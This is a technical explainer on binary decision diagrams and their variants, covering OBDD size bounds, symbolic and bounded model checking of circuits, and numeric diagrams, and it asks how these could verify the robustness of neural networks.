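# Decision diagrams for verifying neural networks, and whether they scale to large models

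## Decision diagrams and the verification question

A binary decision diagram is a graph that represents a Boolean function, whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. C. Y. Lee described such graphs in 1959 and Sheldon Akers popularised them in 1978. Randal Bryant's 1986 paper *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* made them practical by giving them a fixed form and efficient algorithms. Engineers then used them to prove that digital circuits behave as designed, since a diagram of a few thousand nodes can describe a circuit's behaviour on more inputs than any computer could try one by one. Researchers have since tried to use them to prove that a neural network makes no errors on some set of inputs, or to count how many it makes. How well this works, and whether it could ever work for a large language model, depends mostly on how many nodes the diagram needs.

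### From truth table to diagram

A truth table is the most direct way to write down a Boolean function. It has one row for each combination of inputs, so n inputs take 2^n rows. A function that takes a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and its table would have about 10^236 rows.

A decision diagram starts by splitting the function on one input. Write f0 for what remains of f when the input x equals 0, and f1 for what remains when x equals 1. Then

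f = (NOT x AND f0) OR (x AND f1).

This identity is the Shannon expansion, and f0 and f1 are subfunctions of f, the functions left when some inputs are fixed. Splitting f0 and f1 on the next input, and repeating this until no inputs remain, produces a tree. Each inner node tests one input, its two branches stand for the values 0 and 1, and each leaf holds the function's value for one row of the table. So far the tree is larger than the table, with 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes, nearly twice the number of rows (Newton and Verna, 2018, *A Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of the Worst-Case Size*).

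But many of those nodes are redundant, and two rules remove them. The first merges nodes that test the same input if their 0-branches lead to the same place and their 1-branches do too. It also merges leaves with equal values. The second deletes any node whose two branches lead to the same place, since its test makes no difference. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, works through a function that is 1 when x3 is 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 is 1. Its tree has seven tests and eight leaves. The leaves merge into two. Three of the four nodes testing x3 are then identical and merge into one, while the fourth has both branches ending in 0 and disappears. The x2 node on the side where x1 equals 1 then has both branches leading to the shared x3 node, so it disappears too, leaving five of the original fifteen nodes.

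An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, is a diagram that tests its inputs in the same order on every path and that neither rule can simplify further. Each function has exactly one OBDD for a given variable order, and every other diagram of the function with that order is larger. Bryant proved this by induction on the number of inputs that affect the function. If none do, the function is constant and its diagram is a single end point. Otherwise, the root must test the first input in the order that affects the function, because a test of an irrelevant input would have two identical branches and the second rule would have removed it. The root's branches lead to diagrams for f0 and f1, which depend on fewer inputs, so by induction their diagrams are unique. Since the graph contains no duplicates, there is only one way to combine them.

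Because each function has a unique diagram, checking whether two circuits compute the same function means comparing their diagrams, however differently the circuits were designed. A formula that no input makes true has the single end point 0 as its diagram, so a finished diagram immediately shows whether some input makes the formula true. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case, so building the diagram is the hard part.

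### Where the nodes come from

Sieling and Wegener published a theorem in 1993 that gives the exact size of an OBDD. *Asymptotically Optimal Bounds for OBDDs* (Bollig and Wegener, 1999) states it for a diagram that tests the inputs in the order x1, x2, ..., xn. Each way of fixing the inputs before xk gives a subfunction, and the number of nodes testing xk is the number of different subfunctions that depend on xk. Unless the function is constant, the size of the diagram is the sum of these numbers over all the inputs, plus 2 for the end points.

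Bryant's best-known example illustrates the rule. The function is f = a1b1 OR a2b2 OR a3b3, where a1b1 means a1 AND b1, and the diagram tests the inputs in the order a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3. If a1 and b1 are both 1, f is 1 regardless of the other inputs. In the other three cases, f reduces to a2b2 OR a3b3. Only this subfunction depends on a2, so one node tests a2. Every other input also needs only one node, so the diagram has six test nodes and two end points, 8 nodes in all.

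If the diagram instead tests all the a's first, each of the eight settings of a1, a2 and a3 leaves a different function of the b's. For instance, the setting 1, 0, 1 leaves b1 OR b3. No nodes merge while the a's are being tested, and the six levels have 1, 2, 4, 4, 2 and 1 nodes, which makes 16 with the two end points. For n pairs, the earlier order needs 2n + 2 nodes and this one needs 2^(n+1). With 32 pairs, the same function takes 66 nodes in the earlier order and 8.6 billion in this one.

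Bryant explains the gap by imagining a machine that reads the inputs one at a time and must give the answer after the last. As it reads, it has to store any information about the earlier inputs that still affects the answer. If the pairs are adjacent, it only has to store whether both values in some earlier pair were 1, and perhaps the value it just read, but if the a's come first, it has to store all of them. If the machine needs b bits of storage at some point, the diagram's branches must lead to at least 2^b different nodes beyond that point. Parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) needs only one bit of storage, so its diagram has only 2n + 1 nodes, although writing it as an OR of ANDs takes exponentially many terms.

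Finding the best input order is NP-hard, and Bollig and Wegener note that coming within any constant factor of the best is also NP-hard. Programs use rules of thumb instead. Vojnar's *Binary Decision Diagrams* gives the usual ones, which are placing closely related inputs next to each other and, when a diagram starts to grow large, moving inputs one at a time to better positions.

For most functions, no variable order makes the diagram much smaller. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs, but a diagram with s nodes can be written in about s × (2 log s + log n) bits, enough to record each node's input and its two destinations. There are therefore too few small diagrams to represent most functions, which need on the order of 2^n/n nodes. Newton and Verna saw this when they built the diagram of every function of four inputs. The largest had 11 nodes and the average about 10, and in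 their samples with more inputs the gap between average and worst case became negligible. Circuits compress well because people design them with regular structure, which a trained network is not guaranteed to have.

### Counting and combining

A program can count the inputs that make the function 1 in a single pass through the diagram from the bottom up. The end point 1 counts as 1 and the end point 0 as 0. For each node, the program takes the count at each of its two destinations, doubles it once for every input that branch skips, and adds the two results. The doubling is needed because a skipped input may take either value. (The formula in the 1986 paper had an error in the exponent, which Adnan Darwiche of UCLA pointed out in 2001.) The pass through the 8-node diagram goes as follows.

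| Node | 0-branch leads to | 1-branch leads to | Settings of this and later inputs that give 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b3 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 of 2 |
| a3 | 0 | b3 | 0 + 1 = 1 of 4 |
| b2 | a3 | 1, skipping two inputs | 1 + 4 = 5 of 8 |
| a2 | a3, skipping one | b2 | 2 + 5 = 7 of 16 |
| b1 | a2 | 1, skipping four | 7 + 16 = 23 of 32 |
| a1 | a2, skipping one | b1 | 14 + 23 = 37 of 64 |

The answer is easy to check here because f is 0 only when no pair has both inputs equal to 1, which happens in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 64 cases. The work grows with the number of nodes, not the number of inputs counted, so for 32 pairs a pass over 66 nodes covers all 2^64 inputs.

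Building the diagram takes most of the computation. A program starts with a one-test diagram for each circuit input and goes through the gates in order, combining diagrams with the operation of each gate. This procedure, which Bryant named Apply, follows from the Shannon expansion: splitting f AND g on x gives f0 AND g0 when x is 0 and f1 AND g1 when x is 1. The program therefore traverses both diagrams together, one pair of nodes at a time, and stores the result for each pair to avoid recomputing it. The number of pairs is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes, which bounds both the running time and the size of the result. Other operations are faster. Negating a function only swaps the end points, and fixing an input takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

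Bryant reported that he saw the worst case of Apply only when the result itself was large. But it can occur even for well-behaved functions. Bollig and Wegener constructed pairs of functions whose diagrams grow in proportion to n, while the diagram of their combination grows as n² under every variable order. One such step is tolerable, but a circuit with thousands of gates takes thousands of steps, and a modest bound on each does not keep the final diagram small.

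The last operation removes a variable. "There exists an x such that f" is the function f0 OR f1, which is 1 whenever some value of x makes f equal to 1. According to Bryant's 1992 survey, removing each variable takes time at most proportional to the square of the diagram's size. The operation is mainly used to chain parts together. Suppose one diagram relates a circuit's inputs to the values on some internal wires, and a second relates those values to the outputs. Combining the two with AND and then removing the wire variables gives a diagram that relates inputs to outputs directly. Repeating this on the step from one circuit state to the next finds every reachable state, which is the basis of symbolic model checking. The layers of a neural network form the same kind of chain.

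### What there is to verify in a neural network

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The common ReLU activation returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise; a step activation returns only 0 or 1. A layer is a set of neurons with the same inputs, and a network is a sequence of layers in which each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A network that classifies images has one output per class, and the largest output determines the class.

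Training sets a neural network's weights, which seldom reveal what the network computes. Benedikt Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0 and returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13 and returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. It is hard to tell what the second network computes in general, even though it has only nine weights.

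Verifying a network means proving that it has some property on every input in a given set, so the property must be stated in exact mathematical terms. "Recognises dogs" can't be verified because we have no exact definition of a dog in terms of pixels. Robustness can be defined exactly, as the requirement that every input within a chosen distance of a given input receives the same class as that input. For binary inputs, the natural measure of distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two inputs differ. An input within the chosen distance that receives a different class is called an adversarial example. Fairness can also be defined exactly, as the requirement that the class stay the same when only features such as gender or ethnicity change.

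Decision diagrams can represent networks whose inputs and neurons take only two values. In a binarized network, for example, all weights and activations are +1 or −1, which a program can recode as 1 and 0. "The network assigns this image to a different class from the original" is then a Boolean function of the pixels, so it has an OBDD. The next step is to combine that diagram, using AND, with one for "this image differs from the original in at most five pixels". If the result is the end point 0, the network is robust at that distance. If not, one pass over the combined diagram gives the exact number of adversarial examples.

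With 784 pixels, about 2.45 trillion images lie within that distance, but the diagram representing them is small. It only has to track how many pixels have differed so far, and once more than five have, the function is 0 regardless of the remaining pixels. By the counting rule, the diagram has at most six nodes per pixel, or 4,706 in all with the two terminal nodes. The network's own diagram, however, may be too large to fit in memory.

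Qualitative verification checks whether any violation exists, and quantitative verification counts the violations. Qualitative verification does not require a diagram. A SAT solver, which searches for an input that makes a Boolean formula true or proves that none exists, can stop at the first violation it finds. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which builds diagrams for binarized networks, reports that most work on networks with low-precision weights has been qualitative. It argues that the yes-or-no answer is often of little use because an adversarial example "almost surely exists". *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) makes the related point that conventional verification requires a program to work on all inputs, whereas a few counterexamples seem acceptable for a neural network. The count need not be exact. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks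 And its Security Applications* (2019) translates a binarized network into a formula and estimates the number of solutions, with a guarantee that the estimate is probably close.

How useful a count of adversarial examples is depends on where the inputs come from. If errors arise at random, one bad image in a trillion is negligible. But an attacker who can search for that image needs only one, so the relevant question is whether any exist. Within a short enough distance of the original input, a network may have none, and Zhang and colleagues use their diagrams to look for the largest distance at which a network is still robust.

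Most networks in use compute with real numbers, and a standard OBDD cannot represent them. Its nodes branch only two ways and its end points are only 0 and 1, but real inputs and outputs can take a continuum of values. Researchers have to restrict the network to finitely many values or change the diagram, for instance by putting numbers at the end points. If they restrict the network by rounding its weights to a few bits, this can destroy a property that the original network had, as Zhang and colleagues stress, so a proof about one version does not carry over to the other.

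## Circuits with 10^20 states, and the functions that did not compress, 1986 to 1999

A circuit without memory can be checked by comparing its diagram with that of a correct design. Most digital hardware also has storage bits, and its behaviour depends on their contents, which make up its state. A circuit with 97 storage bits has 2^97 possible states, about 1.6 × 10^29. Model checking goes through all the states a system can reach to establish automatically that it always obeys some rule. Early model checkers kept the states in a list or table, and they ran out of memory on systems with many components because each new component multiplies the number of states.

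Kenneth McMillan of Carnegie Mellon University apparently wrote the first model checker based on decision diagrams in 1987, but did not publish it. By 1989 two other groups had published diagram-based methods for particular kinds of circuit. *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke, McMillan and two colleagues, 1990) then gave a general method.

### Exploring states as sets

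A set of states is a Boolean function of the storage bits, equal to 1 for the states in the set and 0 for all others, so it has an OBDD. The circuit's behaviour is another Boolean function, the transition relation T(x, x'). It has two variables for each storage bit, one for the current value (x) and one for the next value (x'), and it is 1 when the circuit can go from state x to state x' in one step. Starting from a set S of initial states, the program repeats four operations:

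1. It combines S(x) and T(x, x') with AND, which leaves only the steps that start in S.
2. It removes the current bits x with "there exists". The result is the set of states that the circuit can reach from S in one step, known as the image of S.
3. It renames x' to x and adds the image to S with OR.
4. It compares the new S with the old one, and stops if they are equal.

The comparison is immediate because each function has only one diagram. The set can only grow and the number of states is finite, so the loop must end. The final set is a fixpoint, meaning another step adds nothing to it. The program then combines this set with the set of forbidden states using AND. The result is the end point 0 exactly when the circuit can never reach a forbidden state.

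*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A three-bit register shifts its contents one place to the left at each step, but a design error makes a 1 enter on the right instead of a 0. The search below starts with the register at 000.

| Round | States found so far | The set as a function of the bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
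| 0 | 000 | all bits are 0 |
| 1 | 000, 001 | the first two bits are 0 |
| 2 | 000, 001, 011 | the first bit is 0, and no 0 comes after a 1 |
| 3 | 000, 001, 011, 111 | no 0 comes after a 1 |

The fourth round only finds 111 again, so the program stops.

The number of rounds can be a problem even when the diagrams are small. A 32-bit counter that starts at 0 eventually reaches every state, and the diagram for "every state" is just the end point 1, but the program needs more than four billion rounds to reach it. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, the journal version of the 1990 paper, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) reduce the number of rounds by combining the transition relation with itself to get a relation for two steps, then four, then eight, so 32 doublings are enough for the counter. They add that the diagrams for these longer relations are often too large to be practical.

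### A processor pipeline

Burch and colleagues tested the method on simple processor pipelines with four registers. For each instruction, the circuit reads two registers, combines their contents and writes the result to a register, in three stages. Since several instructions are in progress at once, a bypass path lets an instruction use the previous result before that result reaches its register. They set out to verify that every instruction puts the correct result in the correct register three clock cycles later, whatever the registers contain and whatever instructions came before.

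With 8-bit registers and exclusive-or as the only operation, the diagram of the transition relation had 42,000 nodes, and verification took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60, a 1980s workstation. The largest pipelines had 12-bit registers and about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. More importantly, the diagram of the transition relation grew only in proportion to the number of bits per register, while the number of states grew exponentially.

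This happened because the circuit treats each bit position in nearly the same way. Burch and colleagues ordered the variables so that those for the same bit position were together. The only signals that pass from one position to the next are the control bits, which select the registers and the operation, and the carry of the addition. A machine that reads the variables in this order therefore stores the same small amount of information at every position, however wide the registers are. Extra instructions were also manageable, since giving an addition-only pipeline an exclusive-or instruction roughly doubled the size of the diagram.

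McMillan worked out more general conditions in 1992. The transition relation grows only linearly with the number of components if they form a line or a tree and each one keeps a bounded amount of information about the others. He identified several real designs that meet these conditions, including a hierarchical cache for a multiprocessor. But the reachable set of such a system can still need an exponentially large diagram, even when the transition relation is small.

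### Multiplication

Burch and colleagues warned that a multiply instruction would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable, because the amount of information passing between bit positions would no longer be constant. Bryant had proved in *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions* (1991) that no variable order avoids this. He considered the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers x and y, at the point when a program has read half the bits of x, no matter which half.

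If y contains only two 1s, d places apart, then multiplying x by y means adding two copies of x, one shifted by d places. We can choose d by pairing each bit in the lower half of x with each bit in the upper half and keeping the pairs in which the program has read exactly one bit. At least n²/8 pairs always remain. The bits in each pair are less than n places apart, so at least n/8 of these pairs have the same distance between their bits. If d is that distance, the addition puts both bits of each of those pairs in the same column.

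The remaining bits of x can be fixed so that they only pass carries along. This leaves the sum A + B of two n/8-bit numbers, where A consists of bits the program has read and B of bits it has not. If the 1s of y are in the right places, the last carry reaches the middle bit of the product, which is then 1 exactly when A + B is at least 2^(n/8).

The program therefore has to store A exactly. Any two different values of A give different answers for some B. If A and B have three bits, for example, the values 5 and 6 for A give different answers when B is 2, since 6 + 2 reaches 8 and 5 + 2 does not. The 2^(n/8) values of A thus leave 2^(n/8) different subfunctions, and the diagram needs at least that many nodes.

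For 64-bit numbers, 2^(n/8) is only 256, so Bryant's bound did not rule out small diagrams for practical multipliers. *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing* (Woelfel, 2000) raised the bound to 2^(n/2)/96 by allowing many more values of y than those with two 1s. *Integer Multiplication and the Complexity of Binary Decision Diagrams*, by Beate Bollig, gives a slightly sharper bound of 2^(n/2)/61 − 4. By that bound, a diagram needs more than 70 million nodes for 64-bit multiplication and more than 3 × 10^17 for 128-bit.

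Even these bounds are probably far too low. Researchers believe that one of the best variable orders alternates between the bits of x and y, starting with the least significant. With that order, the 64-bit case needs more than 1.6 × 10^21 nodes. Researchers built the OBDD of a 16-bit multiplier in 1998, and Bollig knew of no successful attempt at 32 bits.

Bollig points out that three layers of threshold gates can compute multiplication with a number of gates polynomial in n. A threshold gate outputs 1 exactly when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value, as does a neuron with a step activation. So some three-layer neural networks of moderate size have OBDDs that are exponentially large in every variable order. Trained networks may not behave like multipliers, but a small number of layers and neurons doesn't by itself guarantee a small OBDD.

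### Multiplying by a constant

Multiplying a variable by a fixed constant is easier. Bryant's proof also fixes y, but to a value that depends on the variable order. If the constant is known in advance, the program can choose an order that suits it. According to Bollig, reading x from its least significant bit up keeps the diagram of the middle bit below about 3 × 2^(n/2) nodes for every constant, and small constants need far fewer.

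*Construction of Efficient BDDs for Bounded Arithmetic Constraints* (Bartzis and Bultan, 2003) shows why, using equations such as 2x − 3y = 1. The diagram reads the lowest bits of x and y, then the next lowest, and so on, while keeping a running total that starts at −1. Take x = 2 and y = 1. The lowest bits are 0 and 1, so the total becomes −1 − 3 = −4. This is even, as the equation requires, and half of it, −2, carries over to the next position. There the bits are 1 and 0, so the total becomes −2 + 2 = 0. All higher bits are 0, so the total stays at 0 and the equation holds. The diagram only has to keep track of the running total, whose range depends on the coefficients of x and y, not on their length. No level needs more than 10 nodes, so 640 nodes are enough for the 64 bits of two 32-bit numbers.

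For v variables of b bits each, the diagram's size is at most proportional to v × b × (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values). The weights of a trained neural network are constants, so a single weighted sum falls into this easier case if the weights are small integers. With several constraints on the same variables, the diagram has to store a running total for each, and the coefficient sums in the bound multiply. Ten constraints with a coefficient sum of 10 each could require on the order of 10^10 nodes per level. This is an upper bound, and many of those nodes may merge, but Bartzis and Bultan note that deciding whether such a system of constraints has a solution is NP-complete even for one-bit variables.

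### Searching without storing the states

By the late 1990s several large hardware companies had made symbolic model checking part of their quality control, according to a survey by Biere (2003), and memory was its main bottleneck. Model checkers based on diagrams could usually handle hundreds of storage bits, but SAT solvers could handle formulas with thousands of variables. Bounded model checking, which Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, gives the solver a formula with separate variables for the state at each of the first k steps:

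Init(s0) AND T(s0, s1) AND ... AND T(s(k−1), sk) AND (Bad(s0) OR ... OR Bad(sk))

Init describes the initial states and Bad describes the forbidden ones. Any solution of this formula is a path from an initial state to a forbidden one. If there is no solution, the program increases k and tries again, so the first violation it finds is one of the shortest. For a rule of this kind, the formula grows in proportion to k, no matter how many states the circuit can reach. Nobody has to find a good variable order.

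Some rules require that something eventually happens, so a violation is an endless run in which it never does. The faulty register, for example, should eventually become empty from any starting content. Biere and colleagues use the solver to search for a short path that never reaches the empty state, 000, and whose last state leads back to an earlier one. The solver finds that a register starting at 111 can stay there forever.

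The main test compared two designs of a 16-bit multiplier, one output bit at a time. An improved version of SMV, the diagram-based model checker from Carnegie Mellon, verified the lowest eight bits and then exceeded a gigabyte of memory on the ninth. The SAT solver PROVE verified all sixteen in about 18 minutes with at most 5 megabytes. On a barrel shifter, a circuit that rotates the contents of a set of registers, SMV ran out of memory at seven registers, while PROVE took 55 seconds for ten. In a faulty circuit with 15 cells competing for a shared resource, SMV took 24 minutes to find the error and PROVE took one second.

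Biere and colleagues deliberately chose circuits on which decision diagrams were known to do badly, so these results do not show that SAT solvers are better on average. However, in *Symbolic model checking using SAT procedures instead of BDDs*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) reported large advantages for SAT solvers on many other hardware problems, and researchers soon used bounded model checking on a PowerPC processor at Motorola.

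This method has no natural stopping point, because if there is no violation within k steps, there may still be one at step k + 1. The search can safely stop once k reaches the diameter, the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other state reachable from it, but Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute this number. A SAT solver can find the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, which is also a safe limit but sometimes too large to be useful. For example, if every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, but the longest such path visits every state. Biere and colleagues had no usable limit for the correct version of the resource-sharing circuit, and could only show that there were no violations of length 5 or 10. A neural network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers doesn't have this problem, because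 the number of steps is known in advance.

Decision diagrams were still used for tasks that need the whole set of reachable states. A program that stores this exact set can check that the set is complete, count its states, and test them against new rules without repeating the search.

The results with circuits suggest two conditions for a diagram to stay small. First, there must be a variable order in which, at every point, only a little information about the earlier variables still matters, as there is for the pipelines but not for multipliers. Second, the diagrams must stay small while the program combines them, because an intermediate diagram can be too large for memory even when the final one is compact. A neuron with small integer weights meets the first condition. A layer of many such neurons with the same inputs may fail the second, because its diagram may need a separate running total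 for each neuron.

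## Diagrams that return numbers, 1992 to 2005

Between 1992 and 2005, researchers devised several kinds of decision diagram that can return a number, such as a neuron's weighted sum, which an OBDD cannot do. They did so mostly to verify arithmetic circuits and to speed up calculations with probabilities. These diagrams still take Boolean inputs; diagrams that test inequalities between real inputs came later.

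A small example is enough to compare these diagrams. The sum S = x1 + 2x2 + 4x3 + 8x4 has a different value, from 0 to 15, for each of the 16 settings of its binary inputs. A neuron with these weights, a bias of −5 and a ReLU activation outputs R = max(0, S − 5), which is 0 when S is at most 5 and rises from 1 to 10 as S goes from 6 to 15. Unless stated otherwise, the diagrams below test x4 first, then x3, x2 and x1.

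### One diagram per bit, or one end point per value

The simplest method is to write the number in binary and build an OBDD for each bit. A program finds the value by following the inputs through each diagram and adding the place values of the bits that are 1. This works well for S, whose four bits are the four inputs, so each diagram has a single test. For R, subtracting 5 causes borrowing between the bits, and the four diagrams have 4, 6, 6 and 4 tests.

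Lai, Pedram and Vrudhula point out in *Edge-Valued Binary-Decision Diagrams* that arithmetic on such numbers requires Boolean operations on every bit, which can be slow. Multiplying two variables is worse, because the middle bit of the product has an exponentially large OBDD in every variable order.

Bahar, Frohm and colleagues introduced the algebraic decision diagram, or ADD, in 1993. It has the same tests as an OBDD, but its end points can be any finite set of numbers, and the function's value is the number at the end of the path. For example, an ADD can store a matrix if its inputs are the bits of the row and column numbers.

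ADDs are compact when a function has few different values and repeats them in a regular way. S is a bad case because it needs 16 end points and none of the 15 tests above them merge, so the diagram is the full tree. If S had 30 inputs, with weights that kept doubling, its ADD would have more than two billion nodes. R has a smaller ADD, with 11 tests and 11 end points, because the ReLU turns six different sums into 0.

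Thresholds are also easy to apply to an ADD. To find the inputs for which a function is at least 6, a program replaces every end point of 6 or more with 1 and all others with 0, then merges duplicates. The result is an OBDD with no more nodes than the ADD.

### Moving partial sums onto the edges

After the test of x4, S leaves either 4x3 + 2x2 + x1 or the same function plus 8. An ADD needs separate nodes for these two subfunctions. The edge-valued diagram, which Lai and Sastry introduced in 1992, stores the 8 on the 1-branch of x4, and both branches then lead to the same node. In general, a node that tests x and has the number v on its 1-branch represents

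f = x × (v + g1) + (1 − x) × g0,

where g1 and g0 are the functions at the ends of the two branches. The value of the whole function is the sum of the numbers along the path, plus a constant at the root. If x4, x2 and x1 are 1 and x3 is 0, the path for S gives 8 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 11. The diagram has only 4 tests and one end point, and with 30 inputs it would have 31 nodes.

Like OBDDs, edge-valued diagrams are unique for each function, so they can be used to prove that a circuit does arithmetic correctly. For instance, a full adder adds three bits, x, y and z, and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. Lai and colleagues build the diagram of 2 × carry + sum from the circuit's gates and check that it is identical to the diagram of x + y + z.

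### What a ReLU does to the sum

Suppose a program has fixed some of a neuron's inputs and their weighted sum so far is p. Let T be the weighted sum of the remaining inputs, with smallest possible value m and largest possible value M, and let the bias be −c. Without an activation function, the rest of the computation is T + (p − c). Every value of p gives the same function of the remaining inputs up to a constant, so a single node is enough, and p moves onto the edges. With a ReLU, the remaining function is max(0, p + T − c), and it depends on p as follows:

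- If p + m is at least c, the total cannot become negative and the ReLU has no effect. All such partial sums can still share one node.
- If p + M is at most c, the output is 0 for all remaining inputs.
- Otherwise the sign is undecided. The remaining function then has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of p + M − c. Two different undecided partial sums give functions with the same minimum but different maxima, so the functions do not differ by a constant and need separate nodes.

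If no weight is 0, the number of nodes that test an input is therefore the number of different undecided partial sums at that point, plus one if any partial sum is already certain to give a nonnegative total. For R, this gives 6 tests:

| Next test | Partial sums so far | Undecided | At least 5 already | Nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 |
| x3 | 0, 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| x2 | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 4 | 8, 12 | 2 |
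| x1 | 0, 2, 4, ..., 14 | none | 6, 8, ..., 14 | 1 |

The variable order now matters too. S takes 4 tests in any order, but R takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 13 if x1 comes first and x4 last, because the inputs with large weights come too late to settle the sign early.

A step activation has a similar effect. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Ordered Real-Valued Decision Diagrams* (Fargier, Marquis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of adding two n-bit numbers, y and z. If the diagram tests all of y before z, the sum takes 2n + 1 nodes, but no polynomial-size OBDD with that order can test whether the sum reaches 2^n. As in Bryant's proof for multiplication, the OBDD needs a separate node for each value of y. This particular function has a better order, which alternates between the bits of y and z, starting with the most significant, so that there are never more than two undecided partial sums.

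Lai and colleagues apply thresholds with a routine that uses the same distinction. Each node of the edge-valued diagram stores the minimum and maximum of its function. The routine goes down the diagram with a running total and stops on any branch where these limits determine the answer. To test whether S − 5 is at most 0, it starts with −5. If x4 is 1, the total is already 3 and the answer is no. If x4 and x3 are both 0, the total can reach at most −2 and the answer is yes. The routine tests x2 only when x4 is 0 and x3 is 1, and it never tests x1, so the resulting OBDD has three tests. In other cases the routine can take a very long time even on a small diagram, because it may visit the same node with many different running totals.

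Fargier and colleagues worked out which questions about edge-valued diagrams are hard. It is easy to decide whether any input reaches a threshold, because the largest value of a diagram is the length of its longest path, which a program can find quickly. Deciding whether any input gives exactly the value k is NP-hard, because it includes the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to k. A diagram with one node per number can represent all the sums of subsets of the list. Counting the inputs that reach a threshold is therefore hard too. When all values are whole numbers, subtracting the number of inputs with a value of at least k + 1 from the number with a value of at least k gives the number with a value of exactly k. Quantitative verification is thus hard even for a single weighted sum if the weights are arbitrary, although qualitative verification is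 easy. On an ADD, all of these questions take time polynomial in its size, but the ADD may be exponentially large.

### Products

Edge-valued diagrams are inefficient at representing the product of two n-bit numbers, X and Y. If the diagram tests the bits of X first, each nonzero value of X leaves a different multiple of Y. These multiples do not differ by constants, so each needs its own n nodes. In *Factored Edge-Valued Binary Decision Diagrams*, Tafertshofer and Pedram add a second number to each edge, which multiplies the value below it, so all multiples of Y can share the same n nodes. The tests of X still form a full tree, because fixing only some bits of X leaves functions that are not multiples of each other. For two 16-bit numbers, the diagram shrinks from 1,114,095 nodes to 65,551, but its size still grows exponentially with n.

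The binary moment diagram removes the tree as well. Bryant and Chen, in *Verification of Arithmetic Circuits with Binary Moment Diagrams*, rearrange the expansion of a function f into

f = f0 + x × (f1 − f0).

A node's branches lead to f0 and the difference f1 − f0, instead of f0 and f1. The node's value is that of the first branch if x is 0 and the sum of both if x is 1. The edges also carry weights that multiply the value below them. For S, the difference at x4 is the constant 8, so the diagram again has 4 tests.

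In the diagram for X × Y, the first node tests the highest bit of X. One branch leads to the product of X's remaining bits and Y. The other leads to the amount this bit adds when it is 1, which is Y times a power of two. Every bit of X adds such a multiple of Y, so these branches all point to one shared diagram of Y, with different weights. The product of two n-bit numbers therefore takes 2n tests, or 32 for 16-bit numbers. Bryant and Chen used these diagrams to verify multipliers of up to 256 bits. They first proved that each component of the circuit computes its arithmetic formula, then combined the formulas and compared the result with X × Y.

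A neuron, however, multiplies its inputs only by constants, and what causes difficulty is the comparison with zero afterwards. Moment diagrams are poorly suited to this because they store the coefficients of a formula, not the function's values. The formula for S has four terms. The one for R has eight:

R = x2x3 + x1x2x3 + x4 × (3 + x1 + 2x2 + 4x3 − x2x3 − x1x2x3).

The diagram grows from 4 tests to 8. When all four inputs are 1, the value is the sum of all eight coefficients, 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 10, but no end point contains 10. Relabelling the end points therefore wouldn't apply a threshold, as it does in an ADD.

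No other method is likely to be fast for all moment diagrams, because thresholding one is at least as hard as factoring whole numbers. Suppose a method could quickly turn any moment diagram into an OBDD of the inputs that reach a threshold. Applied to the small diagram of X × Y with the thresholds N and N + 1, it would give the pairs that reach N but not N + 1, which are those whose product is exactly N. After excluding pairs in which X or Y is 1, a program could read off two factors of N from any path to the terminal 1.

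Other operations can also be slow. Bryant and Chen note that combining two moment diagrams has no polynomial time bound, because the program may meet the same pair of nodes with many different weights. A moment diagram for a Boolean function can be exponentially larger or smaller than an OBDD. Clarke, Fujita and Zhao found a way to compute, in time proportional to the number of variables, the OBDD of the inputs that satisfy a linear relation. This bound must treat the coefficients as fixed, since otherwise the method would solve the subset-sum problem in linear time. The method does cover a neuron with small integer weights and a step activation, but such a neuron contains no products of variables, so a moment diagram has no advantage over an edge-valued one.

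### Scaling as well as shifting

Sanner and McAllester's *Affine Algebraic Decision Diagrams (AADDs) and their Application to Structured Probabilistic Inference* introduced the affine ADD in 2005 for calculations with real numbers. Every branch has two numbers, c and b, and its value is c + b × (the value below). The format is close to Tafertshofer and Pedram's, but it scales every node's function to have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. It can store sums such as S in one node per input, and also products of one factor per input, such as a constant raised to the power S.

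Probabilities often have this product form. If 15 independent causes can each produce an effect, the probability that none of them does is a product of 15 factors. For one such problem, Sanner and McAllester compared a table with 65,566 entries, an ADD with 125,356 nodes and an affine ADD with 1,066 nodes. A hundred queries took 27.5 seconds with the table, 50.2 with the ADD and 0.7 with the affine ADD.

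Scaling helps little with a ReLU. Undecided partial sums can share a node only if their remaining functions are multiples of each other. This can happen when the remaining inputs allow just one positive output, but with two or more, the ratio between the outputs changes with the partial sum. For R with x4 first, the affine ADD still has 6 tests. With x4 last, the six nodes that test x4 all represent multiples of x4, so they merge into one. This reduces the total from 13 to 8, but the other levels stay the same.

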